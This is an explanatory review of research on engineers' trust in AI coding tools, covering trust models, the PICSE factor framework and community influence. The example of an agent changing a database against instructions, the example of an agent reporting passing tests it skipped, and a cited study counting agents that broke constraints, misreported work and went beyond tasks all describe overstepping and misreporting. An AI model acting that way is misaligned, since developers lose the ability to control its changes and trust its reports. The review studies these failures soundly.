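# Engineers' trust in AI software tools: interview evidence and frameworks

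## What it means to trust a software tool

Trust in AI software tools is the willingness of software engineers to depend on a tool's code, advice or actions when they cannot be sure the result is right and stand to lose something if it is wrong. These tools run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from large amounts of text and source code. Their output tends to look plausible whether or not it is correct, so engineers have to decide how much of it to check. Research on that decision borrows its vocabulary from management theory, studies of autopilots and factory controllers, and moral philosophy, which do not all use the word "trust" in the same way.

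### The tools and the checks around them

Code completion proposes the next few lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts them or keeps typing. A chat assistant answers questions in ordinary language and writes or explains code on request. Both are called coding assistants because the developer still makes each change. A coding agent carries out a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug, by editing files and running commands. It often finishes by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it enters the project.

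Engineers checked code mainly through tests and code review long before AI tools arrived. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare its result with the expected one, so they catch only errors that somebody thought to test for. In code review, another engineer reads a change before the team merges it.

Who depends on whom can vary too. The classic models of trust deal with the simplest case, in which one party depends on one other. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a developer who relies on an agent, and can still inspect, modify or reject its output, from an agent that takes another agent's output as its input. A whole organisation can also depend on what agents add to its shared code.

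### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, trustworthiness is the property of the tool that would justify that attitude, and reliance is what a person does with the tool's output. People don't distinguish the three in everyday speech because they usually occur together.

Suppose a tool writes good unit tests (tests of a single function) but bad database migrations (scripts that restructure a live database). Priya believes its migrations are sound and would run one unread, but company policy forbids it. She trusts the tool with a job it does badly, but she does not rely on it. Tom suspects the migrations are bad, but with a release due in an hour he runs one anyway, so he relies on a tool that he does not trust and that is not trustworthy for this job. Neither of them has ever let the tool write a unit test, because both assume it would test the wrong things. The tool is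 trustworthy for unit tests, but neither of them trusts it or relies on it to write them.

Like Tom, many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but still use them, according to Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*. They object to studies that measure trust by acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accept. Time pressure and the nature of the task also affect acceptance, and even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether that trust was justified. They found that software research rarely defines trust or draws on the established models.

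### From perceived qualities to a risk taken

Most of this literature goes back to a model from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control what the other does.

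The model begins with how a person deciding whether to trust another party perceives that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* means skill within a particular domain; a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is the belief that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable. Past consistency and a match between words and deeds both contribute to that belief. A party can seem strong in some of these qualities and weak in others. Mayer and colleagues describe a would-be mentor with excellent abilities and a reputation for integrity but no attachment to the junior employee, who might therefore hesitate to admit a mistake.

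A person's propensity to trust is a stable trait. Before they have any evidence about a particular party, it is their only basis for trust. Once they have evidence, their propensity can still strengthen or weaken the effect of that evidence.

Trust formed in this way is only a willingness, and it carries no risk until the person acts on it. According to the model, a person deciding whether to act compares their trust with the perceived risk, meaning the likely gains and losses in the situation apart from anything known about the other party. If trust is greater, the person goes ahead. The outcome then changes the person's perceptions of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and these perceptions change trust the next time.

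With a coding agent, the loop might start when a developer asks for a function that converts currencies in an internal report. Colleagues have praised the tool, she tends to trust, and an error would take her an afternoon to fix, so she merges the code after a glance. The code rounds wrongly, and her view of the agent's ability drops, at least for arithmetic with money. When customer invoices need the same function, she writes it herself because her trust is now lower and the risk is higher. If the agent had reported passing tests that it never ran, she might have lowered her view of its integrity instead, and that judgement could easily spread to tasks unrelated to money.

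The model also explains why some behaviour that looks trusting is not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any foul play, because she is then hardly vulnerable. Similarly, a developer who lets an agent run freely on a disposable copy of the code has little at risk. Predictability is also not enough for trust. Employees can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news, but that does not make them willing to bring it.

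Mayer and colleagues built their model from earlier theories and offered it as propositions to test, with no data of their own. They gave no common scale for comparing trust with perceived risk, and they didn't specify how low one of the three qualities can fall before trust fails. They were also writing about people, and their definition requires the trusted party to be perceived as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not, in their sense, trust the weather. A coding agent falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague in how much it appears to act with volition.

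### Trust that matches the tool

Engineers who study how people work with machines had a more practical worry, since both too much trust and too little had already done damage. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The crew's error was *misuse*, which means relying on automation where it does not merit it, while the operators' error was *disuse*, which means rejecting capabilities that the automation has.

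Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes between a person's beliefs about automation and their intention to rely on it. Other factors, such as workload, self-confidence or the effort of switching the system on, then affect whether the person acts on that intention. Lee and See also adapt the three qualities of the Mayer model to machines. Performance (what the automation does) replaces ability, process (how it works) replaces integrity, and purpose (why its designers built it) replaces benevolence.

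Their most useful contribution for software is a vocabulary for the ways in which trust can fail to fit its object:

- *Calibration* is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the capability and may lead to misuse; undertrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.
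- *Specificity* has two forms. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole, and temporal specificity means that it keeps up with changes in capability over time.

Some invented figures show how these work together. A developer uses a coding agent for unit tests and bug fixes that span several files. The table gives the true share of tasks the agent completes correctly and her estimate of that share, before and after an update she does not notice.

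| Task | True rate, before | Her estimate | True rate, after | Her estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | 90% | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Multi-file bug fixes | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

If she does equal numbers of each kind of task, the tool's true average before the update is 65%, and so is her estimate. Her calibration therefore looks perfect for the tool as a whole, although she is wrong by 20 points on each kind of task. She expects 40 bad fixes in every hundred and gets 60, while she double-checks or rewrites tests that were mostly fine. She has some functional specificity, since she rates the two tasks differently, but her resolution is poor because her estimates differ by only 10 points when the tool's capability differs by 50.

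The update raises the true average to 87.5%. Her estimates have not changed, so her overtrust in bug fixes has become undertrust, which is a failure of temporal specificity. She should now trust the agent more. Before the update, she should have trusted it more with tests and less with fixes, so a campaign to "increase trust" would have been wrong for fixes.

Strictly, an estimated success rate is one of the beliefs that underlie trust, while trust itself is an attitude. The estimate also leaves out the stakes. A 60% success rate may be good enough for a script that runs once on a laptop but far too low for code that charges credit cards.

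A person can also reach the right level of trust by accident. Philosophers call trust *justified* when it rests on good evidence and *well-grounded* when the thing trusted is trustworthy, and either can occur without the other. Someone who reads forged performance reports has justified trust in a bad system. With language models, the easiest evidence to get is often the least informative. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these systems can sound confident and warm whether or not they have shown competence, and argues that designers should aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance.

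People who are inclined to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, though this still needs to be investigated.

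### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would not call any of this trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes their usual view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Annette Baier identified that factor by how people feel when things go wrong, since failed trust can leave them feeling betrayed rather than just disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring doesn't betray its owner, because it never had any goodwill to withhold.

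Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against trusting AI. Like a trusted person, an AI system can inspire confidence, be competent, and leave its users exposed to harm. But in Ryan's view it cannot betray them, because it feels nothing towards them and cannot be held responsible for what it does. Some theorists define trust as only a rational prediction of how another will perform. AI meets that standard, but Ryan replies that the standard describes reliance rather than trust. Ryan also argues that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to shift blame to it. Ryan limited the claim to narrow AI, built for specific tasks. Today's coding agents do a much wider range of work, though the argument about feeling does not obviously depend on how many things a system can do.

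In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that people trust objects all the time. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold. A runner on muddy ground relies on each foothold but keeps testing it, and so does not trust it. Nguyen argues that once people stop questioning an object, it becomes part of how they act, and its failure hurts in the way that a failing memory does. Such a failure is a kind of betrayal, even though no bad motive is involved.

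Others look for the moral element in the people behind the machine, so that anger at a broken phone is anger at its manufacturer. Nguyen doubts that this covers every case, since a climber with an old rope needs to know the rope's history, and the maker's good intentions don't help with that. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys further replies. Some philosophers credit AI with a minimal form of agency. Others define trust in AI as relying on it without monitoring it, or as granting it discretion while its designers carry the obligations. Philosophers also disagree about whether a good track record is enough when nobody can explain how a system works. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025) defends trusting such systems against a critic who thinks their opacity rules it out.

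Much of the disagreement is about whether the extra factor must lie in the motives of the trusted party or can lie in the state of mind of the person who trusts. Researchers can study engineers without settling this, because the state of mind exists whether or not it should be called trust. It seems to work differently when people deal with machines. Lee and See describe a study in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Their trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought the controller was automatic.

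The dispute affects how to interpret engineers' reports. When a developer doubts the "integrity" of an assistant, the doubt may concern the company that sells it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accordingly separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developers. The definitions also differ on checking. A developer who reads every line that an agent writes does not trust it in Nguyen's sense, but in the Mayer model she may well trust it and is simply taking little risk. The unquestioning attitude is also hard to reconcile with calibration, since someone who has stopped asking whether a tool works is slow to notice when it stops working or improves.

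### What interviews can establish

Semi-structured interviews provide much of what researchers know about engineers' trust, including the evidence behind PICSE, a framework of factors in trust. The interviewer brings a list of topics and open questions but follows up on whatever seems promising. Researchers then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages, comparing the labels across people and grouping them into themes. A remark such as "I let it write the tests because I can see straight away if they fail" might get the label "errors easy to spot" and be grouped with similar remarks under a theme about checking.

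This method works well for learning which considerations affect a decision and how they connect. It can reveal reasons that no researcher would have thought to put in a questionnaire and distinguish cases that look identical in usage records, such as Tom's reluctant migration and a colleague's confident one.

Interviews are poor at showing how common a consideration is, or how much it matters. Suppose one developer in ten cares about some feature of a tool, and everyone who cares will mention it. If fifteen randomly chosen developers are interviewed, there is a 79% chance that at least one will mention the feature, so the study will probably discover it. But if six of the fifteen mention something, the true share among all developers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. Real samples are worse than random ones, since they often consist of volunteers from a few companies. A person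 who never raised a topic may also not have been asked about it.

It is even harder to tell from interviews how strongly each factor affects trust. People may talk longest about the factor that is easiest to put into words, and they are not always right about what influenced them. If a developer says she always reads the code before merging it, that is good evidence of what she thinks she should do, but weaker evidence of what she actually does. Surveys can estimate how common a view is, experiments can isolate the effect of one factor, and usage records show behaviour, but these methods reveal little about people's reasons unless researchers also ask for them.

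## The PICSE framework and the interviews behind it

PICSE (pronounced "pixie") is a list of 19 factors that influence how much engineers trust their tools. The factors fall into five categories, whose initials spell the name: Personal, Interaction, Control, System and Expectations. Johnson, Bird and colleagues developed the list in 2023 from interviews with 18 engineers, reported in *Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust*. They counted any technology that supports software engineering as a tool, even the text editor Notepad, so the interviews were only partly about AI tools.

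### How the study worked

Twelve of the engineers worked at Microsoft and six elsewhere. They had 1 to 15 years of professional experience, and all but two lived in the United States. Eleven identified as male and seven as female. Most were software engineers, though the group also included a security engineer, a systems engineer and two team leads. The researchers found the Microsoft staff through internal lists, chat groups and referrals, and advertised for the others on Twitter and LinkedIn. They ran one pilot interview and left it out of the results.

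Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked about the engineer's daily work, then about what trust in colleagues meant on a software project and how it worked when coding with them or learning from them. The engineer then defined trust again, this time for tools, and talked about using them to write code, generate tests, and find and fix bugs.

The study has no single definition of trust because each engineer supplied their own. One interviewee distinguished trusting a tool not to sell his data from trusting it not to give him bogus information or break his code. In the Mayer model's terms, the first is about integrity and the second is about ability, and someone could easily have one kind of trust without the other.

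The first author coded all the transcripts, starting with 14 codes from the interview questions and adding more as new topics appeared, for a total of 31. An outside researcher experienced in qualitative work then audited samples of the coded text. The auditor and the team did not disagree about the coding, but the team improved some descriptions on the auditor's advice. This kind of audit is a weaker check than having a second person code the same transcripts without seeing the first person's labels.

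The 31 codes cover the whole interview, including people's current projects and daily tasks, so they are not an earlier version of the 19 factors. To get the factors, the first author went back to the passages about trust in tools, grouped them into themes and merged overlapping themes. The second author then sorted the themes into piles without choosing headings beforehand, a method called an open card sort. The team discussed the piles and renamed some, and these became the five categories.

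### The 19 factors

The authors use the word "contribution" for anything a tool offers an engineer, such as code, a warning, a test or a fix.

| Category | Factor | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Community | Other developers use the tool, and the engineer can find them |
| | Source reputation | The engineer knows or respects the person, organisation or platform that introduced the tool |
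| | Clear advantages | Other users confirm that the tool brings benefits |
| Interaction | Contribution validation support | The engineer can easily check a contribution |
| | Feedback loops | The engineer can feed insights, experience and preferences back into the tool |
| | Educational value | The tool teaches the engineer something |
| Control | Ownership | The engineer developed some part of the tool |
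| | Autonomy | The engineer has the final say over using a contribution |
| | Workflow integration | The tool fits into the way the engineer already works |
| System | Ease of installation and use | The engineer can set the tool up and start using it quickly |
| | Polished presentation | Careful design is apparent on first use |
| | Safe and secure practices | The makers visibly attend to concerns such as security and privacy |
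| | Correctness | Contributions are accurate and suit the program |
| | Consistency | Contributions are accurate and suitable every time |
| | Performance | The tool has few performance problems |
| Expectations | Meeting expectations | Contributions match what the engineer expects |
| | Transparent data practices | The documentation covers the data behind the model, such as its sources and licences |
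| | Style matching | Contributions match the engineer's style |
| | Goal matching | Contributions fit what the engineer is trying to do at the time |

The table uses the name "Autonomy" from the paper's text. The paper's diagram labels this factor "Control", which is also the name of its category.

**Personal.** Engineers consulted different communities. One polled his co-workers, while another leaned towards whatever the wider community preferred. A third read other users' discussions partly to find anything "sketchy" about a tool, so a community could also lower his trust. Source reputation mostly meant the reputation of the individual who had recommended the tool. Engineers disagreed more about brands. One would use GitHub because everybody else does, but another thought too many companies make good tools for the name to matter much.

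Engineers usually learned about a tool's advantages from other people. One engineer became a keen user of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, after co-workers gave a presentation on it. But some had to see the benefits for themselves. One compared this to riding in a self-driving car and watching it notice people crossing the road until he was ready to rely on it. His example does not really fit the factor's definition, which is about benefits that other users have confirmed.

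**Interaction.** Checking a tool's contributions takes time, and one engineer said it could be a great annoyance. Interviewees wanted tools to make checking quick and to give reasons for their suggestions. One noticed that she was treating a tool's changes as if a colleague had written them, and wanted to know the reasons for them. As an example of a feedback loop, an engineer praised VS Code because its developers respond to what users want, which he took as a sign that they care. In the Mayer model, this would be evidence of benevolence, but the developers' rather than the tool's.

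Engineers could seek educational value deliberately, as did one who hoped that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, would help her learn Python. More often, a tool suggested something the engineer would not have thought of. As an example of educational value, the paper quotes an interviewee on contributions he "wouldn't have come to naturally". He also said that such contributions made him expect more help with checking them. Engineers may be least able to judge the suggestions that teach them the most.

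**Control.** Ownership mattered mainly to engineers who build tools themselves. On autonomy, one engineer said she would be comfortable with a tool that adds code by itself if she could at least see and review the code. Workflow integration is similar to ease of installation, but the framework separates them because integration depends more on the user. For example, a tool that installs quickly is still a poor fit for someone who doesn't use the only editor it works in.

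**System** is the largest category. Engineers disliked complicated setup and long documentation, and one thought a tool with visual glitches was probably badly made in other ways too. Most felt strongly about security and privacy. One wanted to see what evidence a tool's makers had for calling it trustworthy. Another said he would not get the first version of a new brain chip and would let other people try it first.

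Correctness meant accurate alerts and good recommendations. Consistency meant both that the tool should behave the same way each time and that its makers should keep maintaining it. One interviewee said that security people are suspicious of any software that no longer gets updates. The two meanings of consistency can conflict, since an update may change behaviour that users had learned to expect. Performance also mattered, because users lose trust in a tool that slows down the computer.

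**Expectations.** Interviewees wanted to know where the data behind a model came from, whether its use was legal and what would happen to the data they supplied. Few mentioned style. Goal matching could mean showing only what was relevant to the current task, or putting the most serious problems first. One engineer doubted that an AI test generator could ever identify the scenarios he cared about. On meeting expectations, interviewees wanted makers to say plainly what a tool can and cannot do, and one thought a tool "should really be good at one thing".

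Some of these answers better explain why people use a tool than why they trust it. An engineer who gives up on a long installation may still think the tool is excellent. One interviewee made the distinction herself when she said she wouldn't join a social network with nobody on it, even if she trusted the brand. Her comment appears under community, as a factor in trust, but by her own account the trust was already there and she lacked a reason to use the product.

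### Trust before the first use

Engineers can form some trust in a tool before they use it. Johnson and colleagues name five factors that can affect trust this early: community, source reputation, ease of installation and use, polished presentation, and safe and secure practices. They leave clear advantages out of this group, although engineers often also hear about those before trying a tool. Engineers can learn about all five early factors from colleagues, documentation or a first look. Correctness, consistency and goal matching take longer to judge because they depend on what the tool does with real work.

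The paper illustrates how toolmakers might use the framework through a fictional example. Aisha leads a team that maintains a suite of engineering tools and is about to build a new one. She can't do much about source reputation directly unless she or her team knows each of the tool's potential users. But if the team puts the tool on GitHub, they can build a community there and benefit from a platform that engineers already know. The team should also follow safe practices and make them visible, keep the setup simple and design the tool carefully. These steps can support each other, since people often ask existing users whether a tool is easy to install.

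The paper also suggests other factors toolmakers could consider, such as correctness, consistency and support for checking. It says the engineers did not mention these explicitly, so this part of the advice goes beyond the interviews.

Aisha's early steps would probably make engineers more willing to try her tool, but they would do less to show whether it works. A good installer and a tidy interface are weak evidence that a tool finds real bugs, and a popular platform hosts both good and bad software. The paper describes such steps as ways to improve "trustworthiness", but several of them would raise trust without changing how reliable the tool is. It also cites an earlier study in which explanations and statements about accuracy raised users' trust in an AI system whose performance had not changed. Some of that increase may have been justified if the statements were true, but false statements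 could raise an engineer's trust just as much.

### How AI tools compared with other tools and with colleagues

The engineers thought it might be harder to make a trustworthy AI tool than a traditional one, partly because they saw AI as "fundamentally closed source". A company can publish the code around a model, but opening up the model itself is much harder. Security practices and support for checking also seemed to matter more for AI tools. People may expect little of any new tool at first, but they expected AI tools to become smarter over time.

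How much the engineers trusted AI depended on the task. They often compared Copilot with IntelliSense, the older autocomplete feature in Microsoft's editors. At the time, only IntelliSense could draw on the user's codebase, so engineers might trust Copilot more for boilerplate (routine code that looks much the same in every project) and IntelliSense more for code specific to their own project. This is an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity, where trust is tied to particular jobs. The gap between the tools has since narrowed because GitHub's agents can now search a project's code. The engineers were also doubtful about AI for debugging, because it was not obvious that the bugs it identified and the fixes it suggested would match what they wanted to accomplish.

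Most interviewees found an AI tool's contributions comparable to a colleague's. They looked for consistency and educational value in both, and expected both to improve. A few disagreed, saying they had to be more vigilant when reviewing and integrating an AI tool's output. According to the paper, the interviewers never asked for this comparison. But they always asked about trust in colleagues first and then asked similar questions about tools, which may have encouraged people to think of the two together.

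### A coding agent, factor by factor

The interviews took place before coding agents were in common use. The researchers posted their script and codebook online on 9 January 2023, in *Supplemental Material for "Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust"* (2023), and one interviewee still hoped to find time to try Copilot. The illustrative case below uses an invented developer and product details from the companies' own documentation.

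Lena works on invoicing software that prints the wrong date for customers in Australia. She assigns the bug to Copilot's cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent works in the background on GitHub's servers, where it can study the project, plan a change, edit a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code), run tests and open a pull request. Lena tells the agent not to change the database structure.

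Most of the factors are easy to apply. Lena's colleagues already use the agent, and she knows the brand. She has nothing to install, because she can assign the bug to Copilot as she would to a colleague. GitHub's *Application card* lists safe and secure practices, including a firewall, automatic scans for security flaws and a rule that the agent can push its changes only to a single branch. She can check the agent's work using the changed code, the test results and a log of its session. If she wants something done differently, she can comment on the pull request and the agent will revise it.

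Two factors have changed since the interviews. Ownership then mostly concerned people who build tools, but Lena's team can write standing instructions for the agent and create specialised versions of it, so ordinary users now own a small part of what they use. Many of them write such instructions. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Shi, 2026) analysed 91 sets of rules that developers had written for their agents and found four main expectations. Following standards and processes is fairly close to style matching, and solving problems effectively is fairly close to goal matching. PICSE covers much of the third, ensuring the quality and reliability of the code, under correctness. It has no single factor for the fourth, collaborating with the developer, though feedback loops cover part of it.

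The other is transparent data practices. How GitHub uses data now depends on the user's plan. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), since 24 April 2026 the company has trained its models on data from people on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, including what they type and what Copilot produces, unless they opt out. The change does not affect Lena, whose employer has a Business plan, but a friend using the same agent on a Pro plan could have good reason to feel differently about it.

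Consistency is harder to apply. One of the 18 engineers expected a service to give the same result every time, but a language model's output can vary from one run to the next, which is why GitHub runs its own evaluations several times. Lena can reasonably expect the agent to fix this sort of bug most of the time, but not to produce the same fix each time.

Now suppose the agent corrects the date but also changes the database, and then reports that every test passed when it had skipped two. The date fix is correct and matches her goal, but the agent broke an explicit condition and misreported its work. PICSE can only account for these failures under "meeting expectations", a factor so broad that almost any failure would count.

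These failures are common among developers' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The paper does not use PICSE, so the last column of the table is an interpretation. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could have more than one label.

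| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Nearest PICSE factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Meeting expectations, loosely |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Goal matching |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | None, though validation support helps to expose it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Correctness |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | Correctness, loosely |
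| Went beyond the task | 10.20% | Goal matching or autonomy |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.87% | Correctness, loosely |

The figures leave out everything that went smoothly, so they are not failure rates. They probably also understate faulty code, because a developer who quietly fixes a small error leaves no complaint in the log. The rate of recorded problems fell over time, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. An AI model labelled the problems, and its labels matched the researchers' about 82% of the time on average. Tang and colleagues did not measure trust, but it seems likely that a developer who catches an agent giving a false report would trust its next report less, and that a framework for agents would need a factor for this.

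PICSE also does not handle actions well. An engineer can read a contribution before using it, but a command takes effect as soon as it runs. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents from tools that mainly generate or complete code, because agents are expected to plan, work with other tools and make decisions. This limitation matters little when Lena uses the cloud agent, because it works in its own temporary environment and she decides whether to merge the result. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) likewise promises users the "final say" on its changes.

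Things would be different on Lena's own laptop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting, described in its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. This setting is now the default for sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, though Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety. Lena could switch back to approving actions herself. If she doesn't, she can still read all the code before she merges it, so she has full autonomy under PICSE's definition, even though most of the agent's commands run on her machine without her approval.

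### Limits of the interviews

Johnson and colleagues did not watch anyone work, and they acknowledge that they collected only thoughts based on remembered experience. They say they opened with questions about people's daily work to help them keep to relevant memories. That may have helped with familiar tools, but it could not help much when people were asked about AI tools they had never used, as some were. The engineer who doubted AI-generated tests, for example, was responding to the idea of such a tool. His doubts are useful evidence of what he expected, but they can't show how his trust would have changed after a month of using one.

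The researchers interviewed a convenience sample of 18 engineers, meaning people who were easy to reach, and stopped at saturation, when new interviews no longer added themes. But saturation depends on who is in the sample. Two-thirds of these engineers worked for one company, and some came through referrals. An engineer who writes flight software might have talked about certification, which is not among the 19 factors. Several of the favourite examples (VS Code, IntelliSense, GitHub and Copilot) are also Microsoft products, and four of the five authors worked at Microsoft Research. These limitations don't make the factors wrong, but they may have led interviewees to speak more favourably of those products.

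The factors also overlap. PICSE's creators tried to reduce this and argue that each factor still adds something distinct. But if a tool suggests code that won't run on the old version of Python a project uses, the failure could come under correctness, goal matching or meeting expectations. A team that scored the tool on all 19 factors might count one mistake three times. The five categories have weaker support than the factors because they come from one person's card sort and a team discussion. *What Needs Attention?* (Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2025) tested the grouping on survey answers from 238 developers and found that it did not fit the data well. And as Baltes and colleagues note, established models of trust did not contribute to PICSE, whose creators discussed earlier theories only after presenting it.

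Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the factors in PICSE no weights. They wanted to identify as many distinct factors as they could, and they cite methodologists who warn against applying quantitative methods to qualitative data, so they discuss what people said rather than how many said it. This is reasonable, since counts from interviews like these are a poor guide to how common a view is.

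However, the paper does give some rough quantities. It reports that "most" interviewees felt strongly about security, that only "a handful" saw AI tools as different from colleagues, and that style came up much less than other factors. Readers will probably treat these as rough measures of how much each factor matters, but they have no numbers to check them against. Such measures matter more for the paper's advice to toolmakers than for its list of factors. A toolmaker with two months left before release could simplify the installation or make the tool explain its warnings. Both would address factors on the list, but the interviews don't show which would change engineers' trust more.

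## How developers form trust from peers and daily use

The engineers interviewed for PICSE said other developers influenced their trust, but the framework doesn't cover what people learn from each other, or how that compares with using a tool themselves. Two interview studies from July and August 2022 examined these questions. GitHub had opened Copilot to the public that June, and developers were discussing it at length online.

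### Other people's experience

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 developers (15 men and 2 women) with a median of 10 years' programming experience. They had used Copilot and rivals such as Tabnine, Kite and Amazon's CodeWhisperer, and had read or posted about them on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and GitHub. The researchers recruited only people who took part in such discussions, so the study can show how a community affects its members' trust, but not how many developers rely on such communities.

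The developers got two kinds of help from online communities. *Community-curated experiences* are posts, videos and discussions in which people show what happened when they used a tool. They help a developer form a view of the tool as a whole. *Community-generated evaluation signals* are the votes, comments and author reputations on code-sharing sites, which help a developer judge a particular piece of code.

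Developers found shared experiences most persuasive when they could picture their own work in them. One tried Copilot after watching someone use it in a YouTube video. Interviewees preferred examples from real projects with many files over predefined programming challenges. They wanted to see failures as well as successes, and to know the language, purpose and setup so that they could repeat the experiment themselves. One developer who saw bad reports of Copilot tried to reproduce them before forming an opinion.

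Developers often became more careful because of what they learned from others. One expected less of Kite after watching a video of its successes and failures, and so avoided disappointment. Another learned from other users that Kite did badly in some languages, and decided to stick to one language. A third had never thought about the licensing of AI-generated code until following a debate on GitHub. A fourth resolved to spend more time checking after reading about a security breach caused by code from Copilot. Developers also worked together on questions that were hard to answer alone, such as which part of a prompt had produced a strange suggestion.

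One developer had read a post claiming that Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file. The developer gave up on the tool when it mostly just completed lines. The claim could have been true for the person who posted it, since results depend on the project, the language and the editor's settings, and people often leave out these details. Some interviewees went to the other extreme and called any use they could not confirm themselves "misinformation".

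Even honest and detailed posts can mislead, because people choose what to post. Suppose a tool gets a certain kind of task right 40% of the time, and a thousand people try it. If one in ten of those who succeed posts about it but only one in fifty of those who fail, readers see 40 successes and 12 failures, and the tool seems to work 77% of the time. If the two posting rates are swapped, because bizarre failures make better stories, it seems to work only 12% of the time. Careful preparation can also mislead. One interviewee stayed up until seven in the morning learning what Copilot would recommend for a project before making a video about it. Viewers might not realise how much practice went into the results they saw.

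On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, an accepted answer suggests that the asker tried the code and it worked. Comments may point out that the code is slow or unsafe, and badges show how much its author has contributed to the site. Copilot offered none of these signals. One developer recalled Copilot suggesting a function that had no bugs but ran slowly, and thought people on Stack Overflow would have explained the problem and offered something faster.

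These signals apply to code that people have posted, so a developer can use them to judge an AI suggestion only after finding posted code that is similar enough. Even then, code that worked for the person who asked may not work in another project. Popularity can also hide a serious objection, as one interviewee pointed out, because a thousand people might vote for a solution while two or three security specialists warn against it. When Cheng and colleagues showed other developers a mock-up with acceptance statistics from Copilot users, one replied that other people's acceptance had nothing to do with the developer's own code.

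Checking suggestions against outside sources also takes time. One interviewee liked Copilot because it saved opening 50 browser tabs, but a developer who checks every suggestion against Stack Overflow loses that benefit. External checks are most useful when the language is unfamiliar or a mistake would have serious consequences.

Opinions in a community are also less independent than they look. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, quotes the view that engineers at the software company Honeycomb are as influenced by Hacker News or Bluesky as by their teammates. It compares this with Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments, in which people often agreed with a majority despite contrary evidence. If twenty people recommend a tool because they all watched the same demonstration, their recommendations add little evidence beyond the demonstration itself.

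Cheng and colleagues use their findings to extend Liao and Sundar's MATCH model of trust in AI. In that model, a tool's interface gives cues about its qualities, and users interpret those cues with rules of thumb. Cheng and colleagues add that other people can show a user more of what the tool does, which they call *collective sensemaking*, and can supply rules of thumb such as "many people have used this", which they call *community heuristics*. They conclude that communities help developers build appropriate trust. The interviews support only the weaker claim that developers felt better informed, because the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with how well the tools performed.

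### Trust in the company behind the tool

*Trust transference* occurs when trust in one party, such as a company, passes to something connected with it, such as its product. A developer who has never used a tool may therefore trust it because they trust its maker. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) uses four randomised experiments to study trust transference between AI creators and their systems. It examines three attributes that might affect the transfer: how far the creator can steer the system, how far the user can steer it, and how autonomously the system acts.

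Who steers a coding agent might matter to whether engineers should trust it. If the vendor decides which files the agent may send to the vendor's servers, the vendor's privacy record is good evidence of how the agent will treat those files. If the customer's own administrator decides, that record matters less and the administrator's competence matters more.

In the Mayer model's terms, a company's reputation is better evidence of integrity and benevolence than of ability. A firm that has protected customers' data for twenty years will probably keep protecting it, but that doesn't show whether its new assistant can write a correct database query. A reputation covers everything the firm sells, so trust based on it is likely to have poor functional specificity. An excellent editor could lead developers to expect too much of an agent from the same company, and a data scandal could put them off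 an assistant that works well.

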